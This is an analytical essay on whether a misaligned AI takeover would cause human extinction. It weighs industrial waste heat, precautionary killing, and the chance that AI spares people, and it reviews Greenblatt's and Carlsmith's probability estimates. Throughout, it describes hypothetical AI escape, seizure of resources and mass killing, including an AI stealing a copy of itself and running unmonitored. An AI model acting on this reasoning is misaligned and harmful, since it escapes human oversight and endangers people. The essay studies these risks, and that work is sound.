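In the same story, some people turn to violence to get control back, and the machines kill them as pests. John Clark Levin thinks this would happen on a much larger scale. He argues that people who learned the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, so they would either stop the AI before it became too strong or force it to exterminate them. He considers it unlikely that humanity would die purely by accident.

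Levin is probably right about any AI that people could still hurt. If the AI already held all power, resistance would matter less. It might kill the few who reached its machines and ignore everyone else, most of whom would still starve. But some people might not starve, and an AI that killed only as a by-product wouldn't search for the last few thousand survivors. Humans would go extinct only if the AI's industry made the whole planet unlivable, including any shelters, or if the AI killed the remaining people as a precaution.

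Soares argues that a superintelligence might get rid of people as a precaution, because people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a real competitor. He thinks this would be easier than watching everyone forever or protecting everything the AI owns from whatever they might build next.

An AI that has only just gained an advantage over humans may have reason to kill them as a precaution, since they could build a rival superintelligence. But building one takes advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, and an AI that controlled the world could take both away without killing anyone. As an AI becomes more powerful, it therefore has less reason to kill humans as a precaution, but the danger from the by-products of its industry grows because it can build more.

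Almost any goal gives an AI a use for resources, but few goals require people to be dead, so hostility needs a different explanation. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that an AI might develop strong preferences about humans because so much of its training involved them. He thinks this is unlikely because, on reflection, the AI would probably care about something less specific than what happens to the people now alive. Levin is more worried, because AIs that defy people today have often slipped into a deranged or openly malicious character. GPT-4o did something like this after training on insecure code. However, saying cruel things is very different from wanting cruel outcomes above all else, and such a character might not last through years of planning.

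Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 15% from industrial expansion, 5% from killing to gain or keep power (including as a precaution), and 4% from AIs that want people dead. These estimates include the chance that the AI cares about people a little. He agrees with Soares that if the AI had all the power and no reason at all to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product.

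### How much industry would overheat the Earth?

Greenblatt mentions boiling the oceans as one way industry might kill everyone. Simple physics gives a rough estimate of how much industry that would take.

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, measured in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The Earth warms until it radiates as much as it takes in. If the greenhouse effect holds back the same share of the heat as before, then

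(new temperature ÷ old temperature)⁴ = 1 + extra heat ÷ absorbed sunlight

This comparison uses figures from Nachtrieb and Smith's *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026). The Earth receives 5.47 million exajoules of sunlight a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) and absorbs 70% of it, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is roughly 6,000 times humanity's energy use of 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Our waste heat currently warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree.

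The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvins (15 °C). To raise it by 10 degrees, total heating would have to be (298 ÷ 288)⁴, or 1.146, times the heat from absorbed sunlight. The extra 14.6% is nearly 900 times the energy humanity uses today.

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings needed | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 7 | 1.2 degrees |
| 900 times | 10 | 10 degrees |
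| 11,000 times | 13 to 14 | 85 degrees (boiling point) |

Nachtrieb and Smith's own calculation implies that boiling takes about 22,000 times present energy use, or one more doubling. They start from 255 kelvins, the temperature at which the Earth would balance its sunlight if it had no greenhouse effect. With energy use growing 15% a year, they find that the Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years. That rate comes from the recent growth of data centres, which still use a small part of the world's energy, so it is not a forecast for total energy use. An AI whose robots built more robots might expand its industry much faster. If that industry doubled every year, it would pass the 10-degree mark in ten years.

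Fuel would be a problem at first. At 900 times today's energy use, the coal, oil, gas and uranium in Nachtrieb and Smith's estimates would last little more than a year. Seawater contains enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel, to last more than 20 million years, but the AI would have to make fusion work on a huge scale. Solar panels on the ground would heat the Earth much less, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed it anyway. Power beamed down from collectors in space would all add extra heat.

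This estimate of the warming is too low because it leaves out how the climate would react. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Doubling carbon dioxide is usually estimated to warm the Earth by about 1.2 degrees without such reactions and about 3 degrees with them. If the same ratio held, ten degrees of warming would take only about 350 times today's energy use.

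The formula also leaves out how long the warming would take. It gives the temperature at which warming would stop, but the oceans absorb so much heat that the planet would take decades or longer to get there. Even with 11,000 times today's energy use, heating all the water in the oceans to boiling point would take roughly 80 years.

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about Nachtrieb and Smith's work, points out that people would be in trouble long before that. Ten degrees of warming would ruin much of the world's farming and at times make parts of the tropics too hot and humid to survive outdoors. It would probably not kill everyone, since some land that is now too cold would become easier to live on. At some point between 10 degrees of warming and boiling, nobody could survive without artificial cooling and food grown indoors. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), which studies the same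 problem for Earth-like planets, likewise describes rising temperatures harming life before a planet loses its liquid water.

An AI could cause all of this without intending harm or even noticing it. The calculation requires about ten doublings of energy use on the Earth's surface, but other by-products could arrive sooner. An AI that covered the world's farmland with panels and factories could starve billions of people even if its energy use barely warmed the planet.

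### Comparisons with animals and earlier humans

People on all sides of the debate cite what humans have done to other species as evidence. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected such precedents as a starting point for forecasts but warned that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". The comparisons are more useful for checking particular steps of the argument than for estimating a probability.

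Aaronson and Barak compare human extinction to that of the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* spread into their lands. The comparison suggests that one intelligent species can replace another without deciding to. But researchers still dispute how much competition, climate and bad luck contributed, and it isn't clear that our ancestors were much cleverer. The two species wanted the same food and shelter, whereas an AI has no use for food. Unlike humans and an AI, the two species also had children together, so many people today carry Neanderthal DNA.

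The decline of horses shows what can happen when a powerful group stops needing a weaker one. Soares notes that the number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, uses horses to argue against the idea that trade would protect us. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer always worth the hay it ate. Similarly, human work might be worth less to an AI than the land and energy needed to keep the worker alive.

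The comparison with horses has limits. Horses depended on their owners for food and largely for breeding, so their numbers could fall because owners stopped replacing them. People feed themselves and have children without an AI's help, so an AI would have to take away their means of doing so to cause a similar decline. Horses also didn't die out, as Soares acknowledges, but he says the remaining ones are here because some people like them, and an indifferent AI wouldn't like people in that way.

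Habitat loss is the closest analogy to death as a by-product. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chimpanzees. Like orangutans, chimpanzees are endangered because people want land and wood, not because anyone hates them. Humans took the forests even though they already had plenty of territory elsewhere.

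This shows that a species can suffer badly from a more powerful one that means it no harm, but it is weaker evidence that humans would die out. Habitat loss is most dangerous to species that live in only a few places or need a particular kind of forest, while rats and pigeons thrive in cities. Humans live on every continent and can change how they live, so in this respect we resemble rats more than chimpanzees. To drive us extinct this way, an AI's industry would have to alter the whole planet at once, whereas human land use has so far left out many areas.

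Ants are perhaps the most popular comparison. A builder who pours concrete over an ants' nest has nothing against ants and may not know they are there. This illustrates indifference well, and how little the ants' wishes count. But ants are still everywhere despite thousands of years of human building. They live on what we leave behind, and killing all of them would be hard and mostly pointless. Ants also can't build anything that would worry us, so the comparison leaves out precaution as a motive for killing.

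The ants' success shows that indifference alone is not enough for extinction. The more powerful species must also use so many resources that nothing livable remains. Humans have never done this to ants, but human industry has never doubled every year, and humans need roughly the same air and temperatures as other animals. Levin observes that electronics could survive in a far wider range of climates than people. A superintelligence would not itself need the planet to stay cool, wet and full of oxygen.

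### Why not leave for space?

The AI might leave the Earth, since space has more sunlight and metal. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a host passes on a listener's question about why the AI wouldn't go somewhere more interesting and leave us alone.

An AI could use the resources of space without leaving Earth. Software can copy itself, so an AI could send a billion copies to the asteroids and keep a billion here, and the copies that stayed would still have uses for the Earth. Yudkowsky adds that having great wealth is not in itself a reason to give any of it away. Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, has $170 billion, but that doesn't mean he will give $77 to a stranger who asks.

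Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that giving an AI modest goals would make humanity much safer, even though such an AI might have no use for the extra resources. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to paint one particular car red. It could always spend more energy on checking that the car was red and on defending it against anyone who might paint it blue. This assumes that the AI keeps pursuing ever smaller gains in certainty, which not every goal-directed system does. But Yudkowsky points out that if OpenAI built an easygoing AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

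According to the supplement, even an AI that wanted only a few distant solar systems would have to start from Earth. Its first rockets, factories and power stations would need Earth's metal and energy. If it didn't care about people, it would have no reason to keep this first stage small or clean. It might also want to act against people before it left, since they could use working chip factories to build a competitor.

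However, an AI would have practical reasons to move industry off the Earth early. Solar collectors in space get sunlight day and night, and an asteroid's weak gravity makes its metal easy to carry away. Heat also makes machines less efficient, because hot solar panels produce less power and hot chips need more cooling. An AI that planned ahead would therefore probably move its heaviest industry into space before the Earth came close to boiling. If it did so when energy use was 100 times today's, waste heat alone would warm the planet by only about 1 degree, or perhaps 3 degrees with climate feedbacks, and people would be in more danger from what industry had done to their farmland.

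But machines can tolerate far more heat than people, so an AI protecting only its machines could let the Earth become deadly to us before it had any reason to stop. It would be even less likely to stop early if it were in a hurry, for instance because another AI was racing it to the same asteroids.

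## Whether an AI might keep some people alive

Everyone would probably die if an AI gave people no weight and used the whole planet for its own purposes. But an AI that gave them even a little weight might spare them, because doing so would take almost none of its resources. Christiano raised this objection in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, and it is the strongest objection to the last step of the scenario.

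### What sparing people would cost

An AI in control of the Earth could eventually use the resources of a vast number of galaxies. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase that total by only a billionth to a trillionth.

For an AI, the main disadvantage of sparing people is delay. It would have to build up its industry more slowly to keep the Earth livable, and Christiano guesses that the delay would be more like a month than a year. Because the universe is expanding, the AI would lose the chance to reach a few of the most distant galaxies during that time.

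An AI would also lose little sunlight by sparing the Earth. Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, but he doesn't expect an AI to give it up. He compares it to $77, the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Arnault wouldn't give to a stranger. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 billion watts, or about five millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth, though growing their food takes much more.

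A powerful AI also wouldn't have to kill people for its own safety. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could protect itself from humans almost perfectly using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter imagined several superintelligent guards for every person and pointed out that even this would take few resources.

When keeping people alive takes so small a share of an AI's resources, even a very weak motive could be enough. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. Christiano notes that humanity would spend far more than that on preserving nature, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods we are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilization that created it. He could accept a 50% chance that it cares a little, but thinks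 10% is too low.

Even so, Christiano thinks a takeover has about an even chance of killing billions of people. He lists four possible reasons and considers the last the least likely:

1. AIs may fight each other, and an AI at war may have to grow as fast as possible or seize what people have in order to win.
2. A fairly weak AI may kill many people during its takeover, either by carrying out threats or because it has no other way to make them harmless.
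3. AIs may want something that conflicts with human survival. One might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to wait, or simply dislike people.
4. AIs may not care about people at all and kill them for the resources.

Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason they would not keep people alive, because an AI with a rival loses much more by delaying to save them. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month, and each will claim a share of space in proportion to its industry. If one stops for a month to move people to safety, it ends up half the size of its rival, and its share falls from a half to a third. It loses a sixth of everything, while a lone AI would have lost a billionth from the same delay. The two AIs could avoid the loss by agreeing that both will wait, but AIs at war may be unable to trust each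 other.

Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, Christiano's main reason for expecting mass death largely disappears, and people's survival depends more on whether that AI cares about them.

### Would it be the right kind of concern?

Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", because the hard part is getting it to care about the right thing at all. If developers could do that, he thinks, making it care more would be comparatively easy.

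Yudkowsky and Soares develop this answer in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement. They imagine an AI with millions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want", and suppose that it spends a billionth of the universe on this one. They then describe ways the result could go wrong:

- The AI grants every wish, and humanity ends the first time someone wishes for that.
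- It changes people to suit its other preferences, as human conservationists might remove parasites from nature.
- It counts all animals nearly equally as "people" and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
- It moves everyone's minds into a simulated world, and whoever first learns to control that world rules it until the stars burn out.

They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. They doubt that an AI would pick up such a preference, or that it would survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself.

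The examples make a good case that an AI's slight concern for humans wouldn't lead to a good future. They are weaker evidence that everyone would die, since people are alive in some of them, though not always in a form they would have chosen. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to build its own improved version of them, and he doesn't count that as sparing us.

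Christiano objected in another exchange that ordinary kindness doesn't work like this. People who are trying to help a weaker creature normally try something else if it hates what they are doing. Humans are also the only highly intelligent minds we know, and they devote far more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures. This single example makes it hard to argue that kindness is extremely rare, though it can't show that kindness is common.

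Soares answered that human kindness usually comes with a wish to improve whoever receives it. He thinks that if humans met a young alien species, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than simply grant its wishes. Still, the exchange moved him somewhat toward thinking that a misaligned AI might warp existing people instead of killing them.

Respect for those who already exist may be a better candidate for the right kind of concern. One commenter suggested that an AI could learn from human culture to leave other beings alone. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if none existed, but it wouldn't replace existing humans with an improved version. Greenblatt also finds this kind of motive plausible. A critic replied that it is a very narrow target, and that if developers had a decent chance of hitting it, most of the alignment problem would be solved.

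### A billionth is still a galaxy

Even an AI with the right kind of concern for people might not spare them. One reader, commenting on a copy of the Redwood Research notes on an online forum, pointed out that if sparing the Earth means giving up a billionth of the reachable universe, it may mean giving up an entire galaxy. The fraction is tiny, but the galaxy contains about a hundred billion stars. The reader compared the choice to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

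Whether an AI would give up resources to keep people alive depends on how its preferences work. An AI that always gives people a billionth of its resources will spare the Earth, however much that billionth turns out to be. Another AI might value humanity's survival as much as the paperclips it could make from one star. It cares about people too, but if it has to choose between them and the galaxy, it will take the galaxy, which is worth a hundred billion times as much to it. This is a case of Thorstad's rapid swamping, since the AI's desire for paperclips never tapers off.

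Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means the first kind, a willingness to make small sacrifices in the decisions the AI actually faces. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that this reflects a quirk of human minds, and that AIs trained to maximize a reward are more likely to compare totals.

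Yudkowsky also points out that if Arnault gave away his fortune in gifts of $77, he would run out before making three billion of them, and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on than that. An AI could likewise have many small interests that don't include people. But people appear throughout its training data, so it is more likely to take an interest in them than in something picked at random.

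### Greenblatt's estimate, line by line

Greenblatt used these considerations to make numerical estimates in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. All the estimates assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. They are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

He starts with deaths from industrial growth:

1. The chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive is about 85%. The motive could be their own concern or the prospect of payment from somebody else.
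2. If they have one, there is about a 20% chance that it isn't enough. The chance that a small motive exists and suffices is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This would probably overcome whatever makes small motives fail, so he lowers the 20% to 15%.
4. Some AIs may not want rapid industrial growth at all, which makes survival slightly more likely.

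He gives three reasons why a small motive might fail. The first is impatience: an AI that values the near future far more than the distant future might see a month's delay as a large loss. Such an AI would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans. The second is a race between AIs that can't coordinate, which is close to Christiano's main worry. The third is neglect. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work, because even a project that needs few resources takes somebody's attention. A superintelligence might likewise want people to survive and never get around to arranging it.

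From these steps Greenblatt concludes that industrial growth has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. He doesn't derive the 15% explicitly, but it matches the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone, in which case he thinks everyone would die. In the other cases where a large share die, the AIs have some motive to spare people, but not enough to prevent those deaths, and some people survive.

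He then adds the other two causes:

| Cause | Death on a large scale | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance | 15% chance |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance | 4% chance |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average | 5% chance |

The extinction column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity killed is therefore 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51%, which he rounds to 50%. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 4 billion expected deaths.

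Greenblatt is especially unsure how many people the takeover itself would kill. He notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because mass killing provokes resistance. In AI 2027, the AIs gain power gradually, and killing people earlier would only have endangered their plan. Several readers objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and AIs would not. That removes one reason for restraint, but an AI that still needed people to run its power plants would also have a reason to spare them.

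The result depends heavily on the 85% in the first step. One reader of the notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If everyone dies when the AIs have no motive to keep people alive, that reader's figure implies at least an 85% chance of extinction, regardless of the other steps. Disagreement about this one guess can explain the whole gap between Greenblatt and someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain.

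Greenblatt has since become a little more pessimistic. In the comments on the forum copy, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25%. It isn't clear whether the second figure covers only industrial growth or all three causes. If it covers only industrial growth, it has risen from 15%, and his total for all three causes would be about a third. If it covers all three, his total hasn't changed. In 2023 he had put the chance of extinction at about a third, so his estimates have varied over time.

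### Could people earn their keep?

People might hope to survive by being useful to the AI. Economists have known for two centuries that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, a principle called *comparative advantage*.

Suppose an AI's machine can write 100 programs or make 10 repairs in a day, while a person can write one program or make one repair. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to make one repair, it could write 10 programs. If the AI gives the person 5 programs in exchange for a repair, the machine can write 10 programs in the time saved, which leaves the AI with 5 more than if the machine had made the repair itself. The person gets 5 programs instead of the one they could have written that day, a gain of 4.

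However, the AI will never trade more than 10 programs for the day's work, because above that it would rather make the repair itself. Suppose the AI could write 50 programs with the land and electricity that keep the person alive for a day. It would then gain at least 40 programs by taking the land and electricity and doing its own repairs. The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but their work is worth less to the AI than the resources that keep them alive. If better machines could make 50 repairs a day, a repair would be worth only 2 programs to the AI, and it would gain even more by taking the resources.

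Restrepo (2025) finds a similar limit in *We Won't be Missed*, which models an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, a worker's wage approaches the value that the computers required to replace them could produce elsewhere. Whether anyone could live on that wage depends on how cheap computing becomes.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* adds that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains from trade. *On comparative advantage and AGI* also distinguishes who should do which job from what the job pays, and reports that the number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe.

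In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett guessed in January 2025 that human wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He stressed that this doesn't mean people would starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful about work, arguing that humans differ enough from AIs to specialise and trade with them, and that humans will control the wealth automation creates.

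After a takeover, these reassurances no longer hold. Dividends and welfare depend on someone enforcing property rights and collecting taxes, and the AI would now control both. It could also take what people own without paying. Soares suggests that a capable enough AI would even take a person apart and use the atoms to build a better trading partner. Trade might protect people while an AI still needs them, which could matter a great deal during a takeover, but it is a poor reason to expect them to survive long afterward.

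### Payment from far away

Somebody else might offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. It could eventually meet aliens who care about us or want to study us. Another proposal, called *acausal trade*, doesn't require any contact. Each party predicts how the other would behave, and both act as though they had made a deal. In Christiano's version, a civilization that kept control of its AIs runs simulations of other AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers. It then rewards the ones that treat their makers kindly. A real AI that has just taken over can't be certain that it isn't in such a simulation. Suppose it puts the chance at one in a million, and the reward is worth a hundredth of a universe. Sparing people is then worth a hundred-millionth of a universe on average, ten times the billionth it would use up.

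Critics object to several parts of the argument. Civilizations that might trade for human survival could be too rare, or could have better uses for their resources. Soares thinks the theories behind such deals are confused. One reader compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which says that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God. The wager is harder to defend if there might be several gods with different demands. Similarly, some distant parties might make a deal to keep humans free and healthy, but others might prefer a frozen copy of humanity or a zoo exhibit. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people considered as bad as death.

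Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on trade with distant parties. In the comments, he put the chance that AIs care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on people at about 35%. He put the chance that such trade would give them enough reason at about 75%, provided the AIs care about it and nobody offers them more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and those conditions held, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, close to the 85% in his first step. Without the trade, the chance would be 35%. Anyone who finds the idea of trade with simulators and aliens unconvincing should therefore consider extinction much more likely than Greenblatt does, unless they are also more optimistic about the AI's own concern for people.

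### What the survivors would have

An AI that cared only slightly about people might choose a way to keep them alive that used few of its resources. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would use the most, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI had. Keeping people physically alive somewhere else would use less. The AI could expand at full speed, move everyone into shelters just before the planet became deadly, and then let the oceans boil. He guesses this would delay it by less than a month. The option that used the least might be to scan people's brains and keep them only as software, which would take perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources.

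Many people would regard that last option as death. Greenblatt counts it as death only if the person would still object after thinking it over. He also counts drastic changes to someone's mind without their consent as death. One reader said that many religious people would find being turned into software and traded to aliens more frightening than dying. Another worried that the AI might store the copies and never run them. Greenblatt agrees that this would be death, but thinks running them would take so few resources that an AI with any reason to do it would.

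Part of the dispute with Soares is therefore about what to call these outcomes. Soares doesn't rule out that humanity could have a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he thinks people would probably have to go through something he calls death first. One commenter on his essay argued that the distinction still matters because most people care more about whether they and their families are killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter compared overstating the danger to telling people that missing a climate target will soon kill everyone.

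The people who think we might survive an AI takeover still find one unacceptable. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about how many people would die should change what anyone does about AI.

Even on a preserved Earth, humans would be permanently disempowered. The AI could decide how many people to support, whether they may have children and what they may build, and nobody could overrule it. If it changed its mind, or a less generous AI replaced it, humans would have no way to defend themselves.

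## How likely the whole chain is

The scenario happens only if every claim it depends on is true. The probability of that is the probability of the first claim, times the probability of the second *given that the first is true*, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. With six claims, the result is about 26% if each of these probabilities is 80%, and less than 2% if each is 50%.

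The words "given that" matter because claims with a shared cause tend to be true together. For example, safeguards that have the same weakness tend to fail together.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He considers AIs that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

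| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such AIs | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. AIs that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than AIs that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some AIs in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
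| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He gives step 3 only 40% partly because training strongly against visible power-seeking might remove most of it, and ordinary tests should catch many of the remaining problems. At step 5, he points out that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. But a world that had allowed that much damage would already be in serious trouble.

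Unlike Paperclipalypse, Carlsmith's chain doesn't require AI to improve itself quickly, and it ends with human disempowerment rather than extinction. If Greenblatt is right that a takeover has about a one-in-four chance of ending in extinction, Carlsmith's 5% implies a little over a 1% chance of extinction, and his revised figure implies at least 2.5%.

Carlsmith doesn't claim much precision. When he uses optimistic and then pessimistic numbers for every step, the result ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess has varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also mentions two doubts that aren't about any single step: detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

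### Does multiplying give too low an answer?

Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the method itself pushes the estimate down, because people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%. An argument with *n* steps then ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever it is about, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith also has a three-step version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%.

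Multiplying the probabilities of a list of conditions can also make survival look unlikely. Soares imagines someone who thinks humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes the danger seriously. If that person gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival comes to 22.5%. Soares uses these numbers, which aren't his own estimates, to show that whichever outcome has to meet the list of conditions will look improbable.

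His other objection is that the steps share causes, and people find it hard to allow for this. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be very hard or easy. If it is very hard, each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those chances gives 1.6%. The true chance of all six is about 27%, because the steps tend to happen together. Once the first five have happened, control is almost certainly very hard, so the sixth has about a 90% chance.

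Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a minimum, because the same outcome could happen in other ways. For example, someone might accidentally release a dangerous AI that didn't look attractive to use. But he would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. One reader of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* found even that far too low, since it means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* suggests starting with how likely humanity is to reach a state where the danger has almost gone, rather than how likely it is to avoid a catastrophe.

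Carlsmith replied to Soares that some predictions do have many conditions, such as the prediction that next New Year's Day, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone judging that prediction should split it up and multiply the probabilities, because treating it as a single claim would hide how much it requires. So the number of steps should match the number of separate things that have to happen, and if several steps depend on one fact, that fact should be its own step.

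When Soares used his own numbers, he got 77% with three steps and 69% with six. The number of steps therefore explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith, who got 5% both ways. The two disagreed about what would happen, including how governments would respond to a warning. Soares thought governments would waste any warning, as he expected them to waste the lessons of the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found that example fairly convincing, but offered the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as a counterexample. He could imagine research bans, and even threats to bomb data centres, if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but doubted that an AI able to do so much damage would stop short of killing everyone.

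A vivid story can create the opposite error by making a chain of events seem more likely than it is. In the book's story, Sable gets around its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, runs that copy unmonitored, gets into biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent and invents microscopic factories. Kraus calls this a vivid and intriguing case but not a knockdown argument. If each of the seven steps had a 90% chance given the ones before, the whole story would have a 48% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the story is only one example and that a superintelligence blocked on one route would try another. That is a good reply unless the routes share a weakness, such as needing human helpers or robots that don't exist yet.

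### Estimates and the events they describe

Most published estimates don't break the risk into steps, and people often compare figures that describe different events. The table lists the figures for each event separately. The figures for individuals come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Those for groups come from a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

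| Event | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate, as quoted in 2026 | 10–20% |
| The same, within ten years | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 10% |
| The same, no date given | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2026 | About 50% |
| The same, within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Marcus Williams of OpenAI, September 2026 | 70% |
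| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Things go "really, really badly" | Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% |
| Catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |
| An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Experts and superforecasters, May–June 2026 | Median 62% and 70% |

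The last two events are much smaller than the others. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so someone could be nearly certain that both events will happen and still think extinction is absurd.

The researchers' 5% is the most frequently quoted figure, but it dates from 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact question, which combined extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% was for extinction. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. The group repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described those results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to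 241 language models and still used the 2023 answers for comparison. The models were trained on human writing, including writing about this survey, so their 10% isn't an independent estimate.

The answer also depends on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who go to such an event are more worried than most, and by then AI had also improved a great deal. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint, that attention to speculative dangers distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That complaint is about priorities and doesn't bear on whether 5% is too high.

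The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. Those figures include every cause, such as nuclear war and disease, so they are upper limits for AI. In 2026 the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about the much smaller AI event in the table. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months, so the 2022 figures may not reflect their current views.

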